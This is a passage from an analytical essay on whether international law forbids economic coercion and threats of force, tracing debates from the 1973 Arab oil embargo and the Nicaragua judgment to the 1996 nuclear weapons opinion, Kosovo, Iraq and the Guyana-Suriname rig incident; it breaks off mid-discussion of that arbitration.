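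The 1961 notes were an odd example of Iceland submitting to pressure, since Britain had conceded a 12-mile fishing limit. Iceland also had leverage of its own. Its government hinted that it might close the American base at Keflavík, which NATO used to watch Soviet submarines, and in November 1973 Britain accepted an interim agreement limiting the British catch.

### The Arab oil embargo

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on 6 October 1973 to recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967. On 17 October Arab oil ministers in Kuwait agreed to cut production by at least 5% a month until Israel withdrew from the occupied territories and the Palestinians regained their rights. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States as it flew arms to Israel, and soon cut off the Netherlands as well. They sorted other importers by their attitude to the conflict. Friendly states received their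 usual supplies, while the rest shared what was left. By early November the ministers had set the total cut at 25%.

The steep rise in the oil price at the same time was a separate decision, in which Iran took part although it did not join the embargo. Sellers who raise their price ask only for money, whereas the states imposing the embargo made an explicit political demand, and some importers responded to it. On 6 November the nine governments of the European Community called on Israel to end the occupation. On 22 November Japan, which bought most of its oil from the Arab states, declared that it might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. The ministers then exempted Japan and most of the Community from further cuts.

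Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait and Syria, which had all sponsored the Vienna amendment five years earlier, took part in the embargo. American lawyers now cited declarations whose legal force their own government had played down. Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein, both American law professors, made the case against the embargo in *The Arab Oil Weapon*, published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1974. Ibrahim Shihata, an Egyptian lawyer who advised Kuwait's development fund, answered them in the same journal that year with *Destination Embargo of Arab Oil*.

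Both sides accepted that the measures had a political purpose, which the ministers' communiqués made clear, but they disagreed about almost all of its implications.

Paust and Blaustein's boldest premise was that the Charter prohibits serious economic coercion as well as armed force. They read Article 2(4) in light of the 1970 Declaration and the Charter's wider aims, and argued that an embargo on this scale endangered peace. Shihata replied that force in Article 2(4) means armed force, and he could cite the defeat of Brazil's amendment. His argument was the stronger one, and Western governments had made it themselves during the 1960s.

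Paust and Blaustein argued next that, whatever "force" means, the declarations of 1965 and 1970 forbid economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights, and that a state has the right to decide its own policy towards Israel. One of Shihata's two answers was that states constantly use trade for political ends, and that the United States, with its embargoes on Cuba and China, did so more than most. A ban that nobody follows is not customary law. Paust and Blaustein could fairly object that one state's breach does not excuse another's, but that objection assumes that the rule already exists, which was the point in dispute.

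Shihata also argued that the Arab states were not demanding that anyone give up a sovereign right, because no state has a right to help another keep territory it has taken by force. This argument has some appeal when applied to the United States, which was supplying the weapons, although in 1973 it was far from settled that arming Israel broke any rule. It is much weaker for Japan, which was not arming Israel and changed its stated foreign policy because it needed oil. If the 1970 clause covers anything short of demands for territory, it is hard to see why it would not cover the pressure on Japan.

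Paust and Blaustein also denied that the Arab states had any excuse, since the importers had not attacked them. Shihata treated the embargo as part of a lawful war. He argued that Egypt and Syria were fighting to recover their own land, that belligerents have always tried to cut off their enemy's supplies, and that a state sending arms to one side can't claim the full protection of a neutral. His argument again applies better to the United States than to the many countries that lost oil only because they had not taken the Arab side.

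The last premise was that the embargo violated trade treaties. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time, generally forbids its parties to discriminate among one another's trade or to restrict exports by quota, and several Arab states also had trade agreements with the United States. Shihata pointed out that few of the embargoing states belonged to the General Agreement. Kuwait and Egypt did, but the treaty has an exception for measures that a party considers necessary for its essential security in time of war or other emergency. Although Paust and Blaustein read this exception narrowly, its wording leaves much to the judgment of the state invoking it, and Egypt, at least, was at war.

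Other lawyers disagreed about whether the embargo was legal. Richard Lillich sided with Paust and Blaustein, and accused the Arab states of hypocrisy for using economic coercion after asking the UN to outlaw it. James Boorman found no breach of international law. Derek Bowett thought the embargo might amount to unlawful intervention but was reluctant to base that conclusion on General Assembly resolutions alone. No importing government took the matter to the International Court of Justice. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, after Israel had agreed to pull back from the Suez Canal but while it still held most of the occupied land.

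Congress responded with its own economic pressure. The Trade Act of 1974 excluded members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, from new American tariff preferences for developing countries. The exclusion also applied to Ecuador and Venezuela, which had not joined the embargo and protested that the measure was coercive.

### Two resolutions in December 1974

The Assembly finished two long projects within days of each other that December. On 14 December it adopted the Definition of Aggression without a vote. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and Bolivia had each wanted such a definition to include economic aggression. The final text defines aggression as the use of *armed* force, and its list of examples includes a blockade of ports by another state's armed forces but no boycott. It also leaves out threats, so a state that announces it will invade another breaks Article 2(4) but does not commit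 aggression until it acts.

Pobjie cites the legal scholar Thomas Bruha's view that the word "armed" in the definition of aggression ended the debate on economic aggression, which had lost much of its importance as relations between the superpowers improved. She does not think the word settled the meaning of force in Article 2(4), because the definition describes aggression as the most serious form of illegal force, which leaves room for less serious forms that may not be armed. Her reasoning is logically sound, but states that still hoped for a broad reading of "force" had passed up another opportunity to put it in writing.

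Another article of the definition rules out any political, economic or military justification for aggression. In an interview published weeks later, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, would not exclude using force against oil producers if there were "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world". Under the definition, such strangulation would not have justified aggression. But Kissinger's remark supports the old Western worry that a state under severe economic pressure will claim a right to use armed force, even if it has always denied that economic pressure is a form of force.

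Two days before the definition, the Assembly had adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which President Luis Echeverría of Mexico had proposed in 1972. Its Article 32 forbids a state to use economic, political or any other measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The article, as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures* (2014), omits the phrase about securing advantages, so the dispute over "or" and "and" does not arise, but "coerce" is still undefined. Article 5 gives countries that produce raw materials the right to form associations and bars other states from using economic or political measures to limit that right, which protected OPEC from economic coercion.

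The charter passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the United States and West Germany voted against it, and Canada, France, Italy and Japan were among those abstaining. These countries accounted for most of the world's aid and a large share of its trade, which weakens any claim that the charter expressed a custom they had accepted. In 1977 the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy applied this reasoning in a dispute over American oil concessions in Libya, declining to treat the charter's article on nationalisation as law because the main industrial economies had not supported it. He did not have to rule on Article 32, the ban on coercion. Western objections had centred on nationalisation and producers' cartels, so the vote is a poor guide to what those governments thought of the ban on its own. Five of the six states that voted against the charter had accepted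 nearly the same wording in a 1970 declaration, which left each of them free to decide what it meant. The sixth, West Germany, had not yet joined the UN.

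## The Nicaragua judgment and the dispute over sanctions, from 1986

The resolutions of the 1960s and 1970s forbade economic coercion but never defined "coerce". In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over a campaign that combined economic measures with armed attacks, which gave the court an opportunity to define the term. The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, had taken power in Nicaragua in 1979, and the United States accused them of arming rebels in El Salvador.

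### The campaign against Nicaragua

The United States gave Nicaragua more than $100 million in economic aid between July 1979 and January 1981. Congress had made the aid conditional on the president certifying that Nicaragua was not supporting violence in other countries. Jimmy Carter did so in September 1980. Ronald Reagan's administration decided in April 1981 that it could not certify this, and ended the aid. Nicaragua's finance minister estimated the loss at more than $36 million a year. In September 1983 Reagan cut Nicaragua's quota for sugar exports to the United States by 90%, which the minister expected to cost another $15 million to $18 million. On 1 May 1985 Reagan banned all trade with Nicaragua and closed American ports to its ships.

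Meanwhile the United States was funding, arming and training rebels, the contras, whose numbers grew from about 500 in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. In early 1984 the United States mined Nicaragua's ports, and speedboat crews working for the CIA attacked oil installations and a naval base. American troops also held repeated exercises with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border. Nicaragua said that American warships patrolled off both its coasts during the August 1983 exercises.

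In April 1985, Reagan told Congress that in return he wanted Nicaragua to stop helping insurgents in neighbouring countries, shrink its army, break its military ties with Cuba and the Soviet bloc, and keep its promises of free elections and a mixed economy. International law prohibits states from arming rebels in neighbouring countries, so the first demand was arguably proper. The size of Nicaragua's army and its choice of allies, however, were for Nicaragua to decide.

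### One sentence on economic pressure

In its judgment of June 1986, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it concerns a matter the other state may decide freely and uses coercion. The judges said they were defining only the parts of the rule they needed for this case, which was mostly about help for armed rebels. They called coercion "particularly obvious" when a state uses force or backs people who do, but gave no test for recognising it in other cases.

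US support for the contras was therefore an easy case. Nicaragua argued that Washington wanted to overthrow its government, and Washington denied it. The judges saw no need to decide, because a state that supports an armed band in order to coerce a government is intervening if the band means to overthrow that government, even if the state itself wants something less. They also held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force, while merely funding them was unlawful intervention but not force. So an act can break the rule against intervention without being force, at least when it funds an armed group.

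Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of the economic measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic intervention. The judges replied in a single sentence, without giving reasons, that "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of" did not violate the rule against intervention.

Reagan's demands were much the same whether he was arming rebels or stopping trade, and the judges had already found that the support for the contras was meant to coerce Nicaragua on matters it could decide freely. So they presumably accepted the economic measures because they did not think them coercive. They may have thought this particular pressure too weak, in which case a harsher embargo on a more dependent country could still be unlawful. Or they may have thought that refusing to trade is never coercion. Hofer (2017), in *The Developed/Developing Divide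 on Unilateral Coercive Measures*, points out that the phrase "such action" fits either reading. The words "as is here complained of" slightly favour the first, since judges who meant to clear all embargoes would not have needed them.

Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, criticizes the judges for testing each American measure separately. Helal accepts that boycotts, aid cuts and financial sanctions are generally lawful, but argues that they become part of what Helal calls a composite breach when a state combines them with unlawful measures in a single strategy to change another state's protected choices. On this view, the embargo was unlawful because the United States was also arming the contras for the same ends.

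This is closer to how governments apply pressure, and Nicaragua's lawyers had argued something like it. It requires proof that the measures belong to one strategy, though Reagan had made that fairly easy by publishing the demands. More seriously, it doesn't help a country whose opponent uses only economic pressure. If State A threatens to stop buying State B's oil unless B cedes an island, and does nothing else, there is no unlawful measure to consider alongside the boycott.

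### Manoeuvres as threats

Nicaragua also complained that the exercises in Honduras were a threat of force, part of a policy meant to frighten its government into accepting American demands. The judges treated the exercises as public knowledge, so Nicaragua easily proved that they took place. But the judges were "not satisfied" that the exercises, in the circumstances in which the United States held them, broke the ban on threats. That ruling was also one sentence long, and the judges did not say which circumstances mattered.

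There is a reasonable case for the result. Honduras had agreed to the exercises, states often train near borders, and nobody had announced that the troops would cross if Nicaragua refused a particular demand. Helal also classes troop movements and manoeuvres as lawful pressure. But the United States did have demands, and it was mining Nicaragua's harbours during part of this period, so Nicaragua's government could reasonably have taken the exercises to mean that worse might follow. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court had at least considered where the British guns were pointing. Here it did not explain what would have turned an exercise into a threat, so the ruling is of little use as a precedent except to show that a state can hold large exercises beside a hostile neighbour without necessarily breaking the rule.

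### The embargo and the commerce treaty

Nicaragua won on the embargo anyway, because of a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation the two countries had signed in 1956. The treaty promised freedom of commerce between them and opened each country's ports to the other's ships. It also required a year's written notice to leave, which Reagan gave on the day he announced the embargo. The judges held by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke the treaty's promise of free commerce and navigation, and by the same margin that stopping trade so abruptly defeated the treaty's purpose.

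They did not extend this to the other economic measures. The sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. Aid was voluntary, and the American statute authorising it had explicitly made it conditional on Nicaragua's conduct.

The treaty did allow measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. Unlike the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, it did not refer to what a party "considers" necessary, so the judges decided for themselves whether the measures were necessary. They noted that the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and that the evidence did not show how those policies had become a threat to essential American interests in May 1985.

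The International Court of Justice thus found the same embargo lawful under the general rule on intervention but unlawful under a specific treaty promise. The judges' remark that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit comes from their discussion of the treaty, not of intervention. A treaty is better protection than the rule against intervention for a country that fears losing its main market. If A had agreed to buy B's oil and to give a year's notice before stopping, B would have a year to find other buyers, and nobody would need to decide whether A's refusal was coercion.

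But the protection a promise gives is limited by its wording. On the judges' reasoning, the embargo breached the 1956 treaty only during the notice period, which ended eight weeks before the judgment. A large state can also insist on a short notice period or a security exception that it interprets for itself, and a small state may have to accept those terms.

Later victims of economic pressure have mostly used treaties too. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut trade and transport links with Qatar and issued thirteen demands, one of which was to close the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A government's decision to let a television station operate is a clear example of a protected choice. Qatar called the measures illegal coercion, but based its international cases on treaties about civil aviation, trade and racial discrimination.

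The United States had withdrawn from the Nicaragua case before the judges heard the merits, and it rejected the judgment. In October 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It lifted the embargo only in March 1990, after the Sandinistas lost an election. The new Nicaraguan government dropped its claim for compensation the following year.

### Votes against sanctions

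Developing countries continued to condemn economic coercion in the General Assembly, where they had a majority. The Assembly opposes what it calls "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions that states impose without Security Council authority. Hofer explains that the term covers European Union sanctions on non-member countries, but not sanctions that an organisation such as the African Union imposes on its own members under its founding treaty.

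In 2015 Idriss Jazairy, the UN's special rapporteur on these measures, asked whether so many resolutions might point to an emerging rule of customary law. Hofer argues that they do not. One problem is that a government can agree with the resolutions' wording and still believe its own sanctions are lawful. A resolution that Hofer quotes, for example, urges states to stop unilateral measures "not in accordance with international law". The other problem is that the votes divide developed from developing countries year after year, and neither side persuades the other.

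States were still divided over sanctions in June 2025, when the UN General Assembly's *International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025) designated 4 December for that observance. The resolution passed by 116 votes to 51, with 6 abstentions. Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were among those abstaining, according to the United Nations press release *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. Ten other European and neighbouring countries, including Norway and Ukraine, backed the European Union's *Explanation of vote* (2025). The European Union has long opposed such resolutions, and its members impose more sanctions than almost anyone except the United States.

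### The Cuba embargo

The United States has kept a broad trade embargo on Cuba since 1962. The UN General Assembly first called for its end in 1992, by 59 votes to 3 with 71 abstentions. According to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026), support peaked at 191 votes in 2015 and 2017, and the United States abstained in 2016.

European governments that vote against the general resolutions have usually voted for the Cuba resolution. These votes can be consistent because the Cuba resolution is directed largely at the embargo's effects on other countries. Xinhua's *UN votes overwhelmingly against U.S. embargo on Cuba* (2026) reports that the resolution names the Helms-Burton Act, a 1996 American law that applies to foreign companies doing business with Cuba, and asks states not to apply such laws. A Spanish hotel company could be sued in Florida under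 this law. Spain's government can object to that and still believe that the United States may refuse to trade with Cuba.

Support has since fallen steeply:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

On 28 October 2026 Cuba won its 34th consecutive UN vote against the US embargo, but its support was at a thirty-year low (Euronews, *Support for UN vote to end US embargo on Cuba falls*, 2026). Gomez's *Resolution Against U.S. Embargo on Cuba Faces Waning Support at UN* (2026) lists Argentina, Austria and Barbados among the states that voted against. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Assembly that "there is no blockade" and pointed to $876 million of American exports to Cuba in the first eight months of the year. Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, displayed a running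 counter of the embargo's cost, which had passed $22.9 million since the debate opened the day before.

American pressure on Cuba grew during 2026, when a fuel embargo worsened the island's energy crisis. Relations with Washington are a more likely explanation for the fall to 130 than dozens of governments concluding, in the same period, that the law allowed more than they used to think. But if politics explains the fall, it may also explain much of the earlier rise to 191, and then neither figure is good evidence of what governments believe the law is.

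### Do votes or practice make custom?

In the Nicaragua case the judges treated states' attitudes to UN General Assembly resolutions, "with all due caution", as evidence of what those states accept as law. They also said that practice must confirm a rule that states have declared, even when both parties to a case agree on it.

State practice does not confirm a ban on economic coercion. The United States and the European Union regularly impose sanctions, and so do some of the governments that condemn them. In June 2016 Russia and China issued a joint declaration against unilateral sanctions "not based on international law". At the time, Russia was restricting Turkish imports and tourism because Turkey had shot down a Russian warplane.

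Frequent breaches would do little to weaken a rule against economic coercion if governments treated them as breaches, as an invader in effect does when it pleads self-defence. But governments usually defend sanctions by saying that they may choose their own trading partners, which amounts to denying that there is a rule to break. Some argue that their sanctions are countermeasures against another state's wrongdoing, as the four Arab states did over closing their airspace to Qatar. But those states conceded at most that they had broken an aviation treaty, not that economic coercion is unlawful in general.

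The states that impose the most sanctions have also objected to a ban at every stage. Even if a ban emerged, they could claim exemption as persistent objectors, a status customary law gives to states that openly oppose a rule while it is forming. A ban that did not bind the United States or the European Union would be of limited use to Cuba.

The practice of imposing sanctions is poor evidence that states generally accept a right to coerce, because more than a hundred governments regularly protest against it. But sanctioning states do not need such a right. Hofer cites the *Lotus* principle, from a 1927 judgment of the UN court's predecessor, under which states may do what no rule forbids. As long as the two sides are deadlocked, a state may stop trading with another, subject to its treaties and to whatever remains of the rule on intervention.

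### How often sanctions work

In 2007 Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg published the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known count of sanctions and their results. They examined 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and judged 34% successful. For each episode they gave one score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which required at least 3 on both. A state that achieved part of its aim with substantial help from sanctions therefore counts as having succeeded. Sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, succeeded about half the time, and those meant to bring down a government succeeded about 30% of the time.

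Robert Pape had already attacked the second edition in a 1997 article, *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. That edition listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted five, a success rate below 5%. He attributed 18 of the others to force. For example, India cut off supplies to the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948, but it also invaded. In eight cases, Pape found no evidence that the target had made the concession. He regarded six as ordinary trade disputes and thought the evidence in the remaining three was too unclear to judge.

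Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had never claimed that sanctions worked alone. They had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, often alongside other pressure, whereas Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. Pape's question is the relevant one for Western governments that defended embargoes in the 1960s as an alternative to war, and his answer was discouraging. But his standard is demanding, because when a government faces both an embargo and an army, an outsider may have no reliable way to tell which of them it gave in to, and Pape's method credits the army in doubtful cases.

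Both counts also consist mainly of sanctions that governments actually imposed. A state that fears sanctions enough to give in has good reason to do so before they start, so the states that end up under sanctions tend to be those that have already decided to resist. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that this makes economic pressure look weaker than it is.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset was designed to include the missing cases. The version that Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi published in 2014 covers 1,412 episodes from 1945 to 2005, including threats that were never carried out. Under a strict definition, a case succeeds if the target gives in fully or partly. A looser definition also includes negotiated settlements, which raises the success rate considerably, although the sanctioning state may concede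 as much as the target in a settlement. Under either definition, threats that end before sanctions begin succeed more often than imposed sanctions.

TIES also has selection problems. Governments presumably prefer to threaten states that they expect to yield. The dataset relies on public records, so it will have missed threats made in private, and nobody can count the policies that governments dropped because they expected sanctions in response. TIES also includes many trade disputes, which Hufbauer and colleagues left out. A dispute over beef imports is easier to settle than one over who governs a country, so the two datasets' success rates are not directly comparable.

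Hofer quotes the International Law Commission's definition of coercion, from a related rule on state responsibility, as conduct that leaves a state "no effective choice but to comply". If the rule on intervention requires pressure that strong, then by these numbers it would cover few sanctions, since most targets evidently had enough choice to refuse. Helal rejects any test that depends on results. Such a test would not count Austria-Hungary's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia as coercion, because Serbia did not fully accept it. That objection is sound against a test of whether the target gave in, but weaker against a test of how much harm the target would have suffered by refusing. However, none of the three collections measures whether that harm left a government with a real choice.

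The findings on threats also show a gap in the Assembly's resolutions. The 2025 text urges states to refrain from "adopting, promulgating and applying" unilateral measures, but a government that only threatens a tariff does none of these. If the target gives in, the threat has worked and there is no measure to condemn. Article 2(4) avoids this problem for armed force by prohibiting threats as well.

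## When a threat of force is unlawful, 1988 to 2007

Article 2(4) forbids threats of force without defining them. The International Court of Justice found no unlawful threat in the Corfu Channel and Nicaragua cases and gave no test for recognising one. Its first test, stated in 1996, closely followed a formula that the British lawyer Ian Brownlie had published in 1963.

### The symmetry rule

Brownlie defined a threat of force as a government's promise, express or implied, to use force unless another state accepts its demands. He considered the threat illegal if the government would have no legal justification for the force it promised. Under this symmetry rule, a threat of force is unlawful exactly when carrying it out would be. State A has no right to invade State B to take B's island, so its threat to do so is unlawful. B may defend itself against an invasion, so it can lawfully threaten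 to sink A's ships if A invades.

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and others argued that the question was too abstract or vague for a court. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, records that the judges voted thirteen to one to answer it. In paragraph 47 of its opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), the court held that threat and use "stand together", so if using force in a given case would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening to use it is illegal too.

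The judges said it would be illegal, for example, to threaten force to obtain territory or to make a state follow, or not follow, "certain political or economic paths". They also pointed out that no state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had claimed a right to threaten force that it could not lawfully use. The advisory opinion is not binding, but this near-unanimity among governments gives the rule considerable weight.

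Under the rule, a lawyer who knows when states may use force needs little extra law on threats. The rule also carries over every disagreement about the use of force. For example, lawyers dispute whether a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, so they must also dispute whether it may threaten to do so.

They also disagree about timing. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Prohibition of Threats of Force*, argues that a threat is legal only if the grounds for using force already exist. On this view, a state may threaten to defend itself only after an armed attack has occurred. B's warning about sinking ships would then be unlawful until A's ships attacked, and by then it would be of little use.

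The more natural way to judge a threat is to imagine that its condition has been met and ask whether force would be lawful at that point. The judges' wording supports this method, because they described states that announce their readiness to defend themselves in order to make an attack less likely, and then tested the legality of the force these states "envisaged". Roscini (2007), in *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law*, also accepts that a state may warn others that it will defend itself if attacked.

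### What the judges left open on deterrence

Some governments told the court that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. In paragraph 48 the judges accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if this readiness is credible. They said it amounts to an unlawful threat if the use the state has in mind would be aggressive, or would be defensive but necessarily excessive. The judges did not apply this test to any state's weapons, and elsewhere in the opinion they declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

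The test is hard for an outsider to apply, because governments keep their war plans secret and are often vague on purpose. In January 2006 President Jacques Chirac declared that France might use nuclear weapons against states that sponsored terrorist attacks on French interests. According to Roscini, Chirac's list of vital interests included "strategic supplies". The speech could mean that France would respond with force if a foreign government stopped selling it oil. That threat would be unlawful, because an embargo is not an armed attack and France would have no right to answer it with force. The speech could also mean only that France would respond to an armed attack on its supply routes, and that threat might be lawful.

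The opinion is also unclear about which rules make a threat unlawful. The court held, by the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. If a threat is illegal whenever the use would be illegal "for whatever reason", a threat to break the laws of war should breach Article 2(4), and most nuclear threats would be unlawful. Yet the judges summed up the rule as requiring that the force conform to the *Charter*, which has no rules on how to fight. A government that deters invasion by threatening to destroy the invader's cities might meet this narrower Charter test but fail the wider one.

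### Sadurska's objection

Romana Sadurska had challenged the symmetry rule eight years earlier in *Threats of Force*, an article in the American Journal of International Law (1988). Roscini sets out her argument before rejecting it. She argued that the Charter forbids force because of its effects, such as international instability and massive abuses of human rights. She thought the Charter's main purpose was to preserve peace, and that it did not promise states freedom from outside pressure. Even a successful threat does much less damage than a war and may prevent one, so she saw no reason to assume that a threat is unlawful whenever the threatened force would be.

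Sadurska also relied on what states tolerate, and found that they tend to accept threats that protect a state's security without violating the target's internal self-determination, threats that vindicate a right the target has denied, and threats that are prudent and weigh the community's interests as well as the threatener's. One measure she had studied, a Swedish ordinance of 1983, threatened force, with or without warning, against foreign submarines found submerged in Swedish waters. It followed a series of Soviet intrusions, and Roscini notes that other states do not appear to have protested.

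Roscini objects that these criteria are political rather than legal, and that the 1996 opinion disproved Sadurska's view. The second objection is somewhat overstated. The opinion shows that the judges disagreed with her and that governments endorsed symmetry in court, but she was describing what governments tolerate in a crisis, which may be quite different. Roscini also cites Nigel White and Robert Cryer, who argued in 1999 that threats tend to escalate into armed conflict.

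If a threat is lawful but carrying it out is not, a government whose target refuses to comply must either back down, which weakens its next threat, or break the law. Sadurska's approach would allow governments to put themselves in that position. It would also leave a threat's legality uncertain until the crisis was over, because nobody can know beforehand whether a threat will prevent violence or lead to it. Her strongest reply is that a ban on threats involves the same uncertainty, because a government that obeys it by staying silent may end up in a war that a threat would have prevented.

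### Yugoslavia, 1998 and 1999

In September 1998 the Security Council demanded an end to the fighting in Kosovo, a Yugoslav province where government forces were battling Albanian separatists and driving civilians from their homes. It did not authorise the use of force. On 13 October NATO, the Western military alliance, ordered air strikes to begin in ninety-six hours unless Yugoslavia complied. Within three days Yugoslavia had signed two agreements, one allowing NATO surveillance flights and the other international monitors. The Council endorsed both later that month.

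NATO's threat fails the symmetry test, because Yugoslavia had not attacked another state and the Council had not approved air strikes. Russia called on NATO to withdraw the order, and China said that it violated the Charter. But on Sadurska's approach the threat looked very good in October 1998, because it had secured a concession that the Council welcomed and NATO had not dropped any bombs.

The success did not last. Yugoslav security forces began returning to Kosovo, and NATO kept the order in place while pressing Yugoslavia to accept a political settlement negotiated at Rambouillet, near Paris, in February 1999. Yugoslavia refused, and on 24 March NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted seventy-eight days. This fits White and Cryer's prediction, since NATO had repeated the threat for months and dropping it would have hurt NATO. NATO's defenders can answer that the violence would have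 been worse without the October threat, and that the expelled Albanians were eventually able to go home, though there is no way to test either claim properly.

Kleczkowska argues that if Yugoslavia had signed at Rambouillet, the settlement would have been void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention. The October agreements are a better example, because Yugoslavia signed them. If the symmetry rule is right, they were void from the start, yet the Council endorsed them. The endorsement could be reconciled with the rule if Yugoslavia's duties rested on the Council's resolution, which could bind Yugoslavia without its consent. Even so, the Council was building on the results of an unlawful threat.

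Kleczkowska also observes that NATO members offered legal arguments for the bombing but none for the threats that preceded it. Belgium, for instance, told the International Court of Justice that the air strikes were a humanitarian intervention or a response to necessity. Her evidence is imperfect, since NATO's secretary-general, Javier Solana, did say in October 1998 that the allies had "legitimate grounds" to threaten force, and two of the statements she quotes come from a 1994 debate about Sarajevo. But nobody seems to have defended the threats in nearly as much detail as Belgium defended the bombing.

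### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States threatened to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The symmetry rule allows this threat, because Kuwait had suffered an armed attack and other states could help to defend it. In January 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, deliberately left Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, with the impression that a chemical attack could bring a nuclear response. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons.

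Stephen Schwebel, an American judge who dissented from the 1996 opinion, asked whether anyone could seriously call this apparently successful threat unlawful. His example is less of a problem for the symmetry rule than it seems, because the United States already had a right to use force against Iraq. The only question was whether a nuclear response would have been excessive or have violated the laws of war.

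A crisis in October 1994 is harder to judge. Iraq moved between 40,000 and 50,000 soldiers to within about thirty miles of Kuwait while demanding relief from UN sanctions, and the United States prepared at least 36,000 troops to respond. Iraq pulled back and recognised Kuwait's borders the following month. Kleczkowska considers both deployments unlawful threats. Iraq had not attacked anyone this time, the Security Council had not authorised force, and in her view a state may not answer one threat with another.

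Her conclusion about the American deployment depends heavily on her view of timing. If Washington was warning that it would defend Kuwait against a second invasion, the deployment was a lawful threat, because the United States could lawfully defend Kuwait at Kuwait's request. But the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, told the Security Council that her government would take "all appropriate action" if Iraq failed to comply with the Council's new resolution, which required it to withdraw the troops. A threat to bomb soldiers for staying in their own country is much harder to justify as self-defence.

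In 2002 the United States and Britain threatened to invade Iraq unless it gave up its alleged weapons of mass destruction. The legality of this threat depends on whether three Security Council resolutions, from 1990, 1991 and 2002, together authorised an invasion. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that they did, but most international lawyers disagreed. Weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. According to Roscini, White later observed that even governments opposed to the war were content with inspections that only a threat of force had made possible.

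This gives some support to Sadurska, but the invasion began in March 2003, when the inspectors still wanted more time. As in Yugoslavia, war followed a threat that had won a concession.

### The gunboats and the drilling rig

Guyana and Suriname, neighbours on the northern coast of South America, both claimed an area of sea that might contain oil. Guyana licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to explore there. On the night of 3 June 2000, CGX's rig, the *C.E. Thornton*, was preparing to drill when two Surinamese navy patrol boats approached and shone searchlights on it.

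The witness statements in the United Nations' *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007) largely agree about what happened next. Major J.P. Jones of Suriname's armed forces radioed the rig's crew that they were in Surinamese waters without permission and had twelve hours to leave. He said they would be responsible for the consequences if they stayed. The crew replied that they did not know they were in Surinamese waters and asked where they should go. Jones told them to go to Guyanese waters, and extended the deadline to twenty-four hours when they said they needed time to start moving. The boats stayed for about an hour and then left.

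Nobody had mentioned weapons or said what the consequences would be. Edward Netterville, the rig's supervisor, took the message to mean that the gunboat crews would feel free to use armed force after the deadline. He had spent more than forty years in the marine and oil industry and had never heard of anyone evicting a rig this way. Graham Barber, who had overall charge of the operation, said he and his colleagues concluded that they had to leave.

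Jones testified that he would "definitely not have used force", since he had no orders to do so and no suitable weapons. The captains of the two boats also said they had no instructions to use force. One had been on at least thirty patrols, mostly expelling unlicensed fishermen, and thought this one was not essentially different.

Guyana took the dispute to a tribunal of five arbitrators under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Most of the case concerned the maritime boundary, but Guyana also claimed compensation for an unlawful threat or use of force. The tribunal found that Jones's order was "an explicit threat that force might be used" and quoted paragraph 47 of the 1996 opinion as the test of legality.

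Suriname argued that it had only been enforcing its law. Its mining decree punished unlicensed mining with up to two years in prison, and it had consulted its attorney general before sending the boats. It cited a 1998 judgment in which the International Court of Justice treated Canada's boarding and arrest of a Spanish trawler as enforcement of fishing rules. Guyana replied that the court had only been interpreting the limits Canada had placed on its jurisdiction. Suriname also relied on a ruling by the Law of the Sea tribunal that allows patrol ships to use force to stop a vessel as a last resort, after signals and warning shots have failed.

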